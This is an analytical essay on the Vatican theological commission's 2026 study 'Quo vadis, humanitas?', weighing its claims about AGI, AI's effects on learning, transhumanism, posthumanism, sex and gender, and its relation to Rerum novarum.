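A second measure is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles in which the player must work out the goal without written instructions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard testing software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Given a gap this large, a single score does not reliably show what a model can do, but both results are evidence against the idea that AI can only perform tasks it has been specifically prepared for.

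After the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era". AGI Society notes that neither gave a definition or a test, and that both run companies that benefit from the claim. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that other specialists rejected it. If AGI means a system that can perform any intellectual task a person can, the failures of judgement suggest it has not arrived. But a system whose time horizon doubles several times a year may not be far from it.

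The commission also describes an "intense race" towards AGI through systems that improve themselves. The race became easier to observe in November 2026, when METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, one of the leading developers. Newsroom America reported the finding as a possible doubling of the pace. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore cannot check the estimate properly, which supports the commission's complaint about undisclosed systems.

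The commission's main objection to AGI does not depend on when it arrives. Like *Antiqua et nova*, the commission ties human intelligence to the body and to relationships, and it adds that each generation educates the next in what gives life meaning. It calls knowledge that does without these "a threat to the true good of humanity". The danger must lie in letting such knowledge replace what people learn by living and by teaching one another, because the claim is too broad if taken literally. It would also cover a railway timetable, which is harmless. People can partly control whether that replacement happens, whatever AI becomes able to do.

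### The essay-writing study

The commission cites one experiment on how AI affects thinking. *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, June 2025) reported on 54 people who wrote essays with different kinds of help. The researchers, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), recruited students aged 18 to 39 from five universities around Boston, according to Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* Each student had 20 minutes to answer a question like those in American college entrance tests, such as "should we always think before we speak?"

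The researchers divided the students into three groups of 18. One group used ChatGPT, another used Google without AI answers, and the third had no tools. Each student wrote three essays under the same condition, in sessions spread over several months. Eighteen returned for a fourth session, in which the ChatGPT users wrote without tools and the students who had written without tools used ChatGPT.

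All the students wore electroencephalography (EEG) caps, whose electrodes record tiny changes in voltage from the brain. The researchers used these recordings to estimate connectivity, or how strongly the signals at different electrodes were related. Students without tools had the strongest and most widespread connectivity, Google users came next, and ChatGPT users had the weakest. ChatGPT users also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them minutes later. In the fourth session, former ChatGPT users still had weaker connectivity in two frequency bands when they wrote without tools. The researchers called the possible long-term harm "cognitive debt".

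#### What the results can support

Kosmyna told Scientific American that the study did not show "dumbness in the brain", and that more connectivity is not necessarily good or bad. It may mean that someone is thinking deeply, thinking inefficiently or feeling overwhelmed. The neuroscientist Adam Green pointed out that the final session had only 18 participants, all returning to topics they had already written about. Former ChatGPT users may have needed different mental resources from people writing on a topic for the first time. Connectivity also rose when unaided writers switched to ChatGPT, which would not be expected if AI simply made brains idle.

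On the project's website, also called *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, the researchers describe the findings as preliminary and warn that they may not apply to other tasks, models or populations. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) made more serious criticisms in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*. They calculated that a study of this design would need about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. The MIT team had run up to 1,000 statistical tests on the EEG data, so many that some differences will look significant by chance, without explaining clearly how it chose the tests or corrected for their number.

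Stanković and colleagues also noticed that the MIT team counted a connection as significant when it was stronger in one group than in another, so a group with fewer such connections does not necessarily have less brain activity overall. In one frequency band, ChatGPT users even seemed to have more such connections than unaided writers. Google users also quoted their essays as well as people without tools did, which doesn't fit well with the idea that handing more work to a tool steadily increases cognitive debt.

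No other team appears to have repeated the EEG experiment. In September 2026, *PAUSE* (2026), a paper on a tool for people who worry about relying on AI, still listed the study as a preprint. Larger experiments have since tested how well people perform once they stop using AI. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Students who had GPT-4 while practising mathematics did 48% better in practice than those without it, but 17% worse in a later exam without help.

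*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 adults. In one, participants solved fraction problems, and some had an AI assistant that was removed without warning before the last three. They solved 57% of those three problems, compared with 74% for participants who never had the assistant. Part of this gap arose because the researchers excluded people who did badly in the first phase, and the assistant helped weaker participants to pass. In a second experiment, the researchers selected participants with a test before introducing the AI, and the gap narrowed to 71% against 77%.

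In this second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the gap may partly reflect existing differences between them. Liu and colleagues also measured effects only minutes after a short session. The results are good evidence that AI help can reduce practice and later performance, but they do not establish lasting damage to the mind.

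#### How much of the chapter depends on it

The commission's argument depends very little on the MIT study, and its account of the four relationships does not depend on it at all. The commission cites the study only in a footnote to paragraph 46, as an example of "various recent studies by MIT", and does not report its results. The footnote follows the sentence about schools limiting knowledge to what AI can process, a claim the experiment did not test. The study is more relevant to the sentence before that one in the document, which says that delegating mental work "could diminish" agility and creativity. The later trials support a cautious version of that claim better than the EEG results do.

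### The poor as "collateral damage"

In the document's final paragraph, 164, the International Theological Commission says that technological development "favours above all those who already have much power". It says any serious risks will therefore be greater for the weakest, who "count for nothing" because they are of no use to the powerful. They may become waste material or "collateral damage", "swept away without mercy".

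The phrase "collateral damage", which in war means harm to people who weren't the target, suits the commission's argument because technology can hurt the poor without anyone intending it. For example, if a welfare office uses a program to detect fraud among 100,000 claimants and it wrongly stops payments to 1% of them, 1,000 households lose their income, and those without savings may not be able to pay the rent while they appeal. The same error rate would do far less harm to wealthy people applying for credit cards, who can go to another bank if a similar program wrongly refuses them.

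The claim that development mainly favours the powerful is less certain. Cheap translation or diagnosis could help a poor village more than a rich city that already has interpreters and doctors, and the commission acknowledges that medical advances have helped many parts of the population. Who gains depends partly on prices, ownership and law, which the commission hardly discusses. It asks Christians to watch, as "humble sentinels", how new developments affect "the least among us", and to respond with "a prophetic word" and "generous involvement", but it does not say what governments or companies should do.

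## The document's case against transhumanism and posthumanism

The International Theological Commission's concern for the weakest is also part of its case against transhumanism and posthumanism. It makes this case at the end of the first chapter and describes an alternative in the other three. The commission starts from the fact that everyone knows they will die and wants more than a limited life can give. Drawing on the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard, it lists four responses. A person can treat the limited world as all there is, escape into an imaginary infinity, try to come to terms with limits, or live with the tension between limits and desire and hope to receive fulfilment as a gift. The commission recommends the last, and suspects the two movements of trying to get rid of the tension.

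### The two movements and human enhancement

The transhumanists described in paragraph 14 want to overcome ageing and death, direct their own evolution and even redesign human beings. The commission calls their view of progress "naively uncritical" and their hope of immortality naive and arrogant.

Posthumanists "in the strict sense" (paragraph 15) doubt that any human form is worth preserving. They emphasise mixtures of human and machine to the point where no firm boundary remains, and they reject the central place that transhumanists still give to human beings. The commission sees this as escapism that begins with a "radical devaluation of the human". If offered a memory implant, a transhumanist would ask how much it improved her memory, while a posthumanist might ask whether her memory had ever been hers alone, since she already depends on notebooks, friends and a phone.

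The vocabulary is confusing because transhumanists also use the word "posthuman". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote several of the movement's standard texts, applies it to future beings who might stay healthy indefinitely, think far better than anyone alive and control their own emotions (*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, 2005). Becoming such a being is a transhumanist goal that many posthumanists in the strict sense do not share. The commission notes the overlap in a footnote but directs most of its objections at both movements together.

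"Quo vadis, humanitas?" finds an uncritical enthusiasm for human enhancement behind both transhumanism and posthumanism. Enhancement here means using medicine, genetics, drugs or electronics to raise people's abilities above what is normal or average. The document's examples include advanced prostheses, implanted devices, and drugs for athletes, workers and soldiers. It also lists artificial fertilisation, which fits the definition badly because couples who use it want something most people can do without help. The commission does not reject all enhancement. It says people must balance what is technically possible with what is "humanly sensible" when deciding how far they may go while keeping the human good as their goal.

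### Resentment of the human condition

The commission's first objection is that transhumanism and posthumanism judge the human condition negatively. It wonders whether "resentment" of real life is a good starting point for progress, or only a temptation to rebel or run away. It objects to the rejection of "the nature of things and of oneself", above all of the body, but not to the struggle against unjust conditions.

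An unbeliever can see some force in this, since a man who despises his body may not be satisfied by any improvement to it. But a bad motive does not make the result bad, since a chemist who finds old age disgusting may still discover a good drug for dementia.

Leon Kass, an American bioethicist, made a similar argument when he asked for respect for the "special gift" of human nature. Bostrom replies that nature's gifts are sometimes poisoned, and that people are right to refuse cancer, malaria, dementia and ageing. He adds that human nature is also a source of murder, torture and genocide. The commission would agree about malaria, and Christians blame murder on sin, not on human nature as God made it. The remaining dispute is whether ageing and death should be refused like malaria or accepted as a proper part of human life.

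Some arguments for the second view are secular. The philosopher Bernard Williams, for example, thought that an endless life would become unbearably tedious. The commission instead relies on the belief that God offers eternal life after death, so its objection depends on Christian premises at the very point where it disagrees with Bostrom.

### Perfection, status and worth

The commission also accuses the movements of "individualistic and elitist perfectionism". It warns that if acceptance depends on becoming more perfect, some people alive now may come to seem "superfluous". Here it quotes Hans Jonas, a philosopher of technology, who wanted people to act only in ways that allow authentically human life to continue on earth. Anyone who believes that people have equal worth regardless of ability can share the commission's fear, whether or not they are Christian.

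Bostrom replies by separating two meanings of dignity. One is moral status, especially the right to a basic level of respect. The other is excellence, which some people have more of than others. A woman with an enhanced memory might be a more admirable historian than her neighbour, but she would have no greater right to a fair trial. Western societies have extended full moral status to men without property, women and non-white people, and Bostrom sees no reason why extending it to posthumans should take it away from anyone else.

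This is a good answer to the claim that enhancement must destroy equality, but it is weaker for people whose status is already in doubt. Bostrom suggests that the status of fetuses, patients with late-stage Alzheimer's disease and the brain-dead should "perhaps be decided separately". For the Church, the Alzheimer's patient is the most important case for a theory of dignity, and Bostrom postpones it. He also says dignity lies in what people are and could become, "not in our pedigree or our causal origin". The commission holds almost the reverse, since it traces every person's infinite worth to the love of the God who willed them into existence.

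In *The New Atlantis*, an American journal often critical of enhancement, *Commentary on Bostrom* makes a related objection to another of Bostrom's essays. It says he adopted the philosopher Aurel Kolnai's idea of dignity as a quality but left out Kolnai's uncertainty, and did not address what dignity ultimately rests on. A secular defender of equal status can answer that question without God, for instance by appealing to the capacity to suffer. That answer would protect the Alzheimer's patient but not an early embryo, which Catholic teaching also protects.

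### Enhanced and unenhanced people

The commission also fears a division between a superior humanity, equipped with technology "to the point of immortality", and a primitive one that is doomed to extinction. It asks whether wealth, culture or willingness to experiment would determine who belongs to each group, and who would have the power to decide. It observes that societies built hospitals, schools and prisons to meet needs that people share. This argument does not depend on theology. If the richest tenth of a country could buy immunity from nearly every disease, they would still pay taxes for public hospitals, but they would have no personal reason to vote for good ones.

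The secular writers George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi went further than the commission and wanted the law to treat inheritable genetic changes as a crime against humanity. They argued that a new species and the old one might try to destroy each other. Bostrom, who quotes them, thinks a continuum of differently modified people is more likely than two species. Societies already contain people of very unequal strength and intelligence, and laws stop one group from attacking another. He points out that the tallest nine-tenths of the population could in principle enslave the rest but do not.

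The comparison with height is a better reply to the fear of war, which the commission does not predict, than to the fear that people's interests will diverge. Tall people fall ill as often as short ones and need the same hospitals, whereas many enhancements are meant to free their users from needs that other people still have. Bostrom concedes that inequality and discrimination could become serious, and says that social problems call for social remedies. The commission could reply that such remedies depend on solidarity, which it expects enhancement to weaken.

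### Religion and the body

"Quo vadis, humanitas?" also objects that the movements portray religion as resigned and fatalistic, a set of dogmas that sanctify the human condition and block research. Bostrom's writing gives this objection some support, since he sets aside in one parenthesis the possibility that posthumans "might offend some supernatural being". The objection may be a fair complaint about how transhumanists treat religion, but it is not evidence that they are wrong about technology.

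*Almost a Blasphemy* (2026), a Commonweal essay reprinted by Catholic Outlook, suggests that the commission's theologians may have missed how religious their opponents are. Its examples from Silicon Valley include people who await superintelligence anxiously, optimise their daily habits like ascetics, and in some cases fear a future AI that will revive and punish those who did too little to bring it about. If this is right, the movements compete with Christianity more directly than the commission supposed.

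The last error the document names is what Pope Francis called neo-Gnosticism. The ancient Gnostics hoped to escape the material world through secret knowledge, and many regarded the body as a trap. Francis saw a modern version in people who seek a purely inward salvation, detached from the body, the community and history. The International Theological Commission finds many of the same features in transhumanism and posthumanism, though it calls the resemblance an analogy.

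The analogy with Gnosticism fits people who hope to copy their minds into computers, since they would treat the body as a container for the mind. It fits life extension much less well. Someone who takes a drug to keep her joints supple at 90 values her body and wants more time in it. Most transhumanists also believe that only matter exists, which no ancient Gnostic would have accepted.

The commission's whole case depends on its claim in paragraph 62 that human beings have a definite form. It identifies each individual's form as the immortal soul, which organises matter into a living body, and holds that the full measure of this form is Christ. This lets the commission ask whether a given change would transform human beings or distort them. The claim also requires more belief than the rest of the case, because a person who doubts that there is a soul cannot use the claim to tell which changes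 are distortions.

### Life as something received

From the second chapter onwards, the commission describes what it thinks the movements overlook. It uses "vocation" to mean much more than a career or the priesthood. In the commission's view, every human being exists because God thought of and willed that person, so life is a call from the start and nobody is superfluous. It contrasts this with the "person without a vocation", whose plans go no further than a profession and economic security. It advises young people to ask what life wants of them before they design their own life project.

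The second chapter's most original argument is about childhood. Transhumanists picture the human being as an adult who chooses improvements, and the commission thinks they forget that everyone is "first and foremost a child". No one arranges their own birth, and in a good home a child is welcome before achieving anything. The commission concludes that dependence on love makes later independence possible. A child is not "a void to be filled", and people who want to improve humanity would do better to give every family the social and economic conditions to raise children.

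The secular philosopher Jürgen Habermas had a related fear that a girl who knew someone had programmed her genes might not feel free, or equal to that person. Bostrom answers that she would have as much choice as if chance had selected her genes, and perhaps more if she were healthier or more talented. He recalls that people in the 1970s wrongly predicted psychological damage to children conceived by in vitro fertilisation.

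He addresses how many paths are open to the child more than her relationship with her parents. If they paid for musical ability and she hates the violin, she can still become a plumber, but she may feel that she has broken a contract. Parents who pay for years of lessons can create the same feeling, so genetic choice would make an existing danger worse. The commission's ideal of welcoming a child before she achieves anything applies to both cases, and nonbelieving parents can adopt it.

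The third chapter applies the same idea to identity. The commission rejects both the view that people can invent themselves from nothing and the view that they must fit roles others have prepared. It compares forming an identity to sewing oneself a made-to-measure suit from cloth one has received, rather than putting on a ready-made uniform. The commission adds that people can make mistakes when they reimagine who they are.

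In paragraph 118, on disability, the commission describes dependence and vulnerability as part of every human life, and the voices of disabled people as a "radical challenge" to a culture that throws people away. It denies that God directly wills congenital disabilities, but says a disability can be an inescapable part of someone's identity and an opportunity for "good, wisdom and beauty". It cites only Alasdair MacIntyre's *Dependent Rational Animals* here, a philosophical book on why people who depend on one another need the virtues.

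The commission admits that the subject is delicate and deserves fuller study. Disabled people disagree among themselves about cures. A man who has been deaf since birth may regard sign language and the deaf community as his home and refuse an implant, while a woman with a painful spinal condition may want above all to be cured. The commission's paragraph gives a reason for his refusal but no reason for her to refuse treatment, and the commission's praise of medicine elsewhere suggests that it would not want her to.

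### The four polar tensions

The fourth chapter borrows from Romano Guardini, a Catholic philosopher of the twentieth century, the idea that human life consists of opposites that need each other. A person who suppresses one side damages both. The commission names four of these "polar tensions", and says how it thinks Christ fulfils each of them:

- Body and spirit form one person, so neither a purely material nor a purely spiritual account of human beings is adequate. Christians expect the resurrection of the body as well as the survival of the soul.
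- Man and woman differ for the sake of communion and new life, and have the same dignity. The commission holds that even the risen body keeps its sex.
- Individual and community depend on each other, because people become themselves in families and societies that must not absorb them. The Church's communion is meant to unite them without erasing anyone.
- The finite and the infinite meet in a creature who has limits but is open to everything, including God. Believers know that God loves them within their limits and hope for a fullness they cannot imagine.

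The commission thinks transhumanists and posthumanists simplify these tensions. The idea of a tension explains why a treatment can go wrong by serving only one side, as when a drug makes an employee more productive but leaves him no time for his family. It is of little help in deciding how much alteration is too much, since spectacles, a pacemaker and a brain implant all alter the relation between a body and its limits.

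### Divinisation

The commission accepts that people can become more than they are, and quotes Francis, who wrote that "we become fully human when we become more than human". Six centuries before transhumanism had a name, Dante used the verb *transumanar* in the first canto of the *Paradiso* for passing beyond the human condition by entering into communion with God. Early Church theologians called this divinisation, or *theosis* in Greek. Athanasius wrote in the fourth century that the Son of God became human "to make us God", by which he meant that we would share in God's life, not that we would become a second god.

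"Quo vadis, humanitas?" argues that people desire, at least implicitly, something infinite. Finite beings cannot make anything infinite, so no technology can satisfy this desire, and only God can. The commission therefore calls divinisation the "exact opposite" of transhumanist self-deification, although both begin from the same longing. It adds that there can be no "trans" or "post" that Christ has not already anticipated.

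A transhumanist can reject the first step, because she may want fifty more healthy years and have no interest in infinity. In that case, the commission's argument does not address what she wants. Even if the argument succeeds, it gives no one a reason to refuse a treatment, because grace and medicine are compatible. The argument works best against people who expect technology to bring them salvation.

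Divinisation is a more familiar theme in the Orthodox churches than among Western Christians. In *Orthodoxy, Magnifica Humanitas, and transhumanism*, Woloschak, an Orthodox writer and professor of radiology, finds "the same theological intuition" in Leo's encyclical of May 2026, which also discusses transhumanism and posthumanism. Woloschak calls the encyclical a contribution to a dialogue that both churches are only beginning.

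Christian transhumanists accept much of this but reach a different conclusion. Christian Transhumanism's *On the Magnificence of Humanity*, a response to the encyclical, agrees that human beings find fulfilment in love and not by escaping their humanity. But it doubts that Christian humanism, which it describes as a Renaissance philosophy, has the intellectual tools for the digital age, though it does not say which tools are missing. It proposes to combine Christian humanism critically with transhumanism. One reader asked why the movement speaks of becoming "more than human" instead of "more fully human", as if God's creation of human beings had not been enough. The sentence the commission quotes from Francis contains both phrases, so the wording alone does not separate the two sides, who differ over whether technology can have a part in the process.

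### A treatment against ageing

Suppose a yearly injection slows the buildup of damage in cells, so that people who would have lived to about 80 live to about 120 and stay healthy for most of that time. The commission cannot forbid Catholics to take it, but its criteria provide arguments for and against particular uses.

Much in the document would support an injection that delayed heart disease and dementia, because it would do what the commission praises medicine for doing. The text also sets no maximum length for a good life.

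The document's objections would apply directly to other uses of the injection. A clinic might sell it as the first step towards abolishing death. A government might leave it so expensive that only the rich could afford it, or an employer might dismiss people who refused it. Advertisers might teach the public to find wrinkled faces repulsive. A secular critic could object to most of these uses too, and laws on price, employment and advertising could prevent some of them without banning the injection.

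The commission leaves at least three questions open:

1. **Is the injection a therapy or an enhancement?** The commission defines enhancement by what is normal or average, and the average moves. Bostrom points out that people now live about three times as long as their ancestors did in the Pleistocene, the last ice ages. The injection would be an enhancement for its first users and routine medicine for their great-grandchildren, although the drug would not have changed.
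2. **Does the motive matter?** One patient wants to see her grandchildren grow up, and another cannot bear the thought of dying. The commission's first objection applies only to the second, but a regulator has to approve or reject the drug for both.
3. **What would happen to children?** In a stable population without migration, the number of births each year equals the population divided by the average length of life. A country of 80 million people who live to 80 has a million births a year. If they live to 120 and the population stays the same, it has about 667,000. The commission accuses transhumanists of losing interest in new births, but here births fall by a third even if everyone loves children.

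The third question would probably trouble the commission most, because childhood is so important to its view of human life. A country could instead let its population grow, which would use more land and energy. The commission advises balancing the possible and the sensible, which means taking both drawbacks seriously but doesn't settle which one to accept.

### The dispute over sex and gender

In paragraph 117, the International Theological Commission calls accepting one's own "body as sexed" one of the greatest challenges facing culture today. It wants people to see this body as a gift, not a prison or material to modify. In a footnote, it quotes *Dignitas infinita*, a 2024 declaration by the Vatican's doctrinal office, which says that a sex-change intervention "as a rule, risks threatening" a person's unique dignity. The declaration allows medical help for people with genital abnormalities.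 In paragraph 136, the commission says that being a man or a woman is not "a contingent variable" that people can manage according to how they perceive themselves.

Readers on the Catholic right welcomed this. *Commissione teologica e transessualità* (2026), a comment in the conservative Italian newspaper La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana three days after the document was published, concluded from paragraph 117 that transsexuality disfigures the image of God. The commission disapproves of changing one's sex, but it does not say this. It also teaches that every person's dignity is inviolable, and the declaration it quotes refers only to a risk.

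The best-known opposing criticisms date from 2024 and concern the declaration. DeBernardo (2024), who directs New Ways Ministry, a group that supports LGBTQ Catholics, objected in *Vatican Document on Human Dignity Fails LGBTQ+ People* that the declaration offered transgender and nonbinary people "not infinite, but limited human dignity". Nicolete Burbach of the London Jesuit Centre, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), said the Vatican still failed to engage with queer and feminist approaches to the body and simply dismissed them as subjecting the body to human whims. Burbach's criticism also applies to the 2026 text because the commission repeats the declaration's conclusion and discusses no transgender author or medical study in either paragraph.

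The commission makes its case on sex reassignment harder to argue by placing it in a chapter against transhumanism. A transgender man who takes testosterone wants a beard and a deeper voice, which about half of adults have without treatment, so this is not enhancement under the commission's own definition. Bostrom also connects sex reassignment with transhumanism, using it to show that technology can already change an important part of someone's identity, and he asks for tolerance.

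The duty to accept the body as given also cannot settle the matter alone. Surgeons who repair a baby's heart do not accept it as given, and the declaration permits operations on genital abnormalities. Catholic moralists usually answer that such operations restore a function, while transition may remove a healthy one. That reply depends on the further belief that the difference between man and woman has a permanent meaning and exists for communion and procreation. A reader who does not share this belief may accept everything the commission says about receiving life as a gift and still think that a transgender person can receive that gift gratefully and change her body.

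### Is the description fair?

Paragraph 14 defines transhumanism much as Bostrom (2014) does in *Introduction—The transhumanist FAQ*, as a movement that wants to improve the human condition fundamentally, eliminate ageing and greatly increase human capacities. The movement's premise is that humanity is still in "a comparatively early phase" of its development, which supports the charge that transhumanists are dissatisfied with people as they are.

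Two of the commission's other descriptions are less accurate. It calls the movement uncritical, but the same definition includes the study of the "potential dangers" of these technologies. It also calls the movement elitist, although the definition asks for technologies that are "widely available". The commission cites "Transhumanist Values" (2005) for its own definition. In that essay, the same philosopher warned that misused technology could widen inequality or even end intelligent life, and wanted everyone to have the opportunity to become posthuman. A movement can produce an elite without wanting one, and the commission's criticism would have been easier to defend if it had predicted that result instead of attributing elitism to the movement.

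The commission also attributes to both movements the slogan that "everything that technology can do must be done" to improve the human condition, but names no one who said it. Bostrom does not believe it. He writes that not all change is progress, accepts that society may prohibit genetic interventions that would harm a child, and wants anyone planning to launch a superintelligent machine to show first that doing so is safer than the alternative.

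Part of the problem is that the commission lists transhumanist and posthumanist books in its introduction, but cites only Aquinas, Jonas, Francis and the doctrinal office in the paragraphs that set out its objections. Catholic Outlook observes that the text does not really refute the movements in detail. It defends this by saying that the theologians mainly want to reject the assumption that machines could reproduce what matters about human beings. That is a reasonable aim for a religious text, but it does not excuse attributing to opponents views they have denied in print.

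Christian transhumanists are the document's clearest omission. The commission contrasts faith with transhumanism throughout and remarks that the movements' manifestos make "no easy reference to prayer". Yet Christian Transhumanism speaks of its own "prayerful contributions" and of cooperation with the Holy Spirit. The commission might judge it incoherent to combine Christian faith with transhumanism, but it would need to argue for that.

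Posthumanists have more reason to complain. The Global Posthuman Network's *Open Request for Dialogue with Pope Leo XIV on Posthumanism* objects that the encyclical "significantly misunderstood, and thus misrepresented" posthumanism. The network, an international community founded in 2010, did not address the commission's text. The commission distinguishes posthumanism from transhumanism at the outset, but then accuses both of pursuing enhancement and despising the body.

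Those charges do not fit Rosi Braidotti, whose book *The Posthuman* (2013) the commission cites. She argues that European humanists took a particular kind of man as the standard for everyone and ranked women and colonised peoples below him. She also insists that thinking depends on a body and its surroundings, and criticises the fantasy of escaping them. Francesca Ferrando, another philosopher the commission cites, rejects the division between mind and body. Their views differ from Gnosticism and are closer to the commission's own view that human life makes no sense apart from other creatures.

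The commission calls its position "situated anthropocentrism", which means that human beings depend on the rest of creation and have a unique and central value within it. Posthumanists accept this dependence but deny that humans have a special rank. The commission fears that without this rank nothing will protect people who are of no use to the powerful. A possible answer from Braidotti's history is that the rank did not protect the women and colonised peoples whom humanists placed below their standard. The commission could reply that those humanists betrayed the principle by failing to apply it to everyone, but it does not discuss her argument.

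## How the document compares with Rerum novarum and earlier Vatican texts

In *Rerum novarum*, Leo XIII also wrote about people whom the powerful could wear out and discard. He thought of them as employees and asked what their employers owed them. The International Theological Commission quotes Leo XIV's comparison of AI to a new industrial revolution in paragraph 4 of *Quo vadis, humanitas?* but does not return to it.

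### How much of the industrial comparison the document contains

The words "industrial revolution" appear only in that quotation. Later mentions of a revolution refer to a digital or an information revolution. None of the document's 200 notes cites *Rerum novarum*, *Quadragesimo anno*, *Laborem exercens* or *Centesimus annus*, and the oldest social encyclical in them is John XXIII's *Pacem in terris*, from 1963. The closest link to *Rerum novarum* is *Octogesima adveniens*, Paul VI's 1971 letter for its eightieth anniversary, which the commission refers to on technology and the growth of cities.

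This is partly because the anniversary of *Gaudium et spes* led the commission to begin its survey of Catholic teaching with the Second Vatican Council. But the commission cites nothing from the chapter of *Gaudium et spes* on economic life, which discusses pay, unions, strikes and property. It also cites the Vatican's *Compendium of the Social Doctrine of the Church* nine times, but never the chapter on work.

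The main text mentions work only in passing, as when the commission says that AI affects people at work, or that a vocation is more than "finding a job to earn a living". It does not discuss wages, unions or who should own the machines. Paragraph 103 even lists "economic security" among the limited aims of young people who do not see life as a vocation. The commission mainly has a comfortable Western culture in mind, but people without economic security would be unlikely to consider it a limited aim.

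*Quo vadis, humanitas?* cites Leo XIV in only eight notes, four of which concern technology or his choice of name. More than fifty notes cite Francis, which is unsurprising because the theologians largely planned the study during his papacy. The latest text the document cites is *Dilexi te*, of 4 October 2025, so Leo's speech on exclusion and weak unions later that month may have come too late to use.

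The commission also differs from Leo on whether the present has a precedent. By calling AI part of "another" industrial revolution, Leo implied that the Church had met something like it before and had teaching ready. "Quo vadis, humanitas?" calls today's technological development "unprecedented" in the planet's history and says it exposes people to "risks never before imagined". These descriptions can both be true, because some of the problems are old, such as a warehouse manager's power over the staff, and others are new, such as a clinic offering to redesign their children. Still, anyone who sees a precedent will look up what the Church said in 1891, whereas the commission sees none and starts again from first principles.

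### What workers are owed and what a human being is

Leo XIII asked what workers are owed, while the commission asks what a human being is. There is a good case that answering the first question requires some answer to the second. Carbajo-Núñez (2026) makes a version of this case in *Quo vadis, humanitas? Human development and integral ecology*, quoting Francis's view that there can be no integral ecology "without an adequate anthropology" and adding that there can be no human development without one either. *Rerum novarum* supports the point, since Leo XIII's argument for a just wage starts from the claim that nobody may bargain away the duty to preserve human life.

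New technology makes the dependence easier to see. Suppose a haulage firm offers its drivers double pay to take a drug that keeps them safely awake for thirty hours. The pay is far above Leo XIII's minimum, and the drivers accept the offer. Leo XIII also forbade work beyond a person's strength, but the drug increases the drivers' strength. Anyone who still objects needs a view of what sleep, family life and the body are for, and the commission is trying to supply one.

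One counterargument is that people have often agreed on protections for workers while disagreeing about human nature. Britain and Germany had labour laws before Leo XIII wrote Rerum novarum, and socialists, liberals and Catholics have since defended minimum wages for different reasons. It is also easy to make general statements about humanity without acting on them, as when a company praises human dignity at a conference but doesn't raise anyone's pay.

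The commission writes in paragraph 63 that transhumanist demands may act as "a sort of mass distraction from humanity's most urgent problems", drawing resources and energy away from people who are suffering. Critics could apply this warning to the document itself, because its long rebuttal of transhumanism keeps attention on the same subject. Transhumanism and posthumanism come up in about 25 of its paragraphs, while the closing section on the poor is a single paragraph. Amor Pan, who coordinates a bioethics observatory at Spain's Fundación Pablo VI, thinks that even this paragraph was shoehorned in, along with the one on Mary before it.

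The charge of distraction is only partly fair, because the poor appear elsewhere in the document. The commission wants people to look at history from the side of its victims, and says that progress risks "trampling over the corpses of the defeated". It also asks, in general terms, for just international institutions with real authority and for banks that put the real economy before profit. In a single letter, Leo XIII went from a view of human nature to particular duties for employers, governments and workers' associations. The commission does not go on to set out such duties, so its study alone gives a worker very little to put to an employer. Stopping there is reasonable for an advisory body, especially as Leo XIV issued his own encyclical on AI, dated 15 May 2026, soon afterwards.

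### The three texts side by side

The table compares the study with *Rerum novarum* and *Antiqua et nova*, the Vatican's 2025 note on AI. The last column gives paragraph numbers.

| Subject | *Rerum novarum* (1891) | *Antiqua et nova* (2025) | *Quo vadis, humanitas?* (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Just wage, rest, limits on hours, workers' associations | Gains in productivity; fears of monitoring, deskilling and replacement | Passing mentions (32, 37, 106) |
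| Ownership | Private property as a right, with duties; more people should own | Criticism of AI's concentration in a few companies | No theory of property; complaints about profit and hidden market power (22, 36, 39, 71) |
| War | Conflict between classes, hardly any between states | Ban on the use of autonomous weapons | Doubts about automated attacks (40); sin as the root of war (142) |
| Education | Children kept out of factories until body and mind are ready | AI as a help within a pupil's bond with a teacher | Fear that schools will teach only what AI can process (46); education for a vocation (103–104) |
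| The body | Workers' health and strength | The body as necessary to human intelligence | The body as a gift, not raw material (47, 57, 117–118) |
| Future of the species | Not a subject | Possible danger to humanity from AI | The main worry: a divided, replaced or "superhuman" humanity (23, 58–59, 128, 159) |

*Rerum novarum* is most detailed in the first two rows, where *Quo vadis, humanitas?* is least detailed, and it does not address the topic of the last row. The three texts overlap most on the body, but they discuss different subjects, moving from a miner's exhaustion to a machine's lack of a body to a healthy person's wish for a different body.

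### What the commission takes from Antiqua et nova and what it adds

The commission cites *Antiqua et nova* in seven footnotes, all in the first chapter, but never quotes it. It relies on that text for the distinction between narrow and general AI, and also cites it on the goal of technological progress, fake news and technology as a substitute for God. The most important citation is a footnote to the statement that people already use AI in civilian and military life. It refers readers to paragraphs 49 to 103, nearly half of *Antiqua et nova*, which contain the practical judgements on work, medicine, education and war. The commission left these subjects to an existing text with more authority than its own, so a reader who skips the footnotes will not learn that the Vatican wants someone to be accountable for each automated decision.

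The commission goes furthest beyond the earlier note, *Antiqua et nova*, in its discussion of identity. *Antiqua et nova* compares human beings in general with machines to show that intelligence means something different in each. The commission also asks how someone becomes a particular person. Catholic philosophy traditionally answered with the terms "substance" and "person", which name whatever stays the same in someone over time and supports their dignity. The commission keeps that answer but finds it incomplete.

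A woman who emigrates, learns a new language, marries and changes her trade is still the same person, though almost everything she would say about herself has changed. The commission accepts such changes as normal, but adds that identity gets harder to form as a society offers more professions, interests and religions to build it from. These parts need a centre to hold them together, which the commission calls the "heart", meaning the whole person, body and spirit, and not only the emotions. For Christians, it says, being a child of God puts the other parts in order. The only alternatives it names for people without faith are the love of a family and a place among a people.

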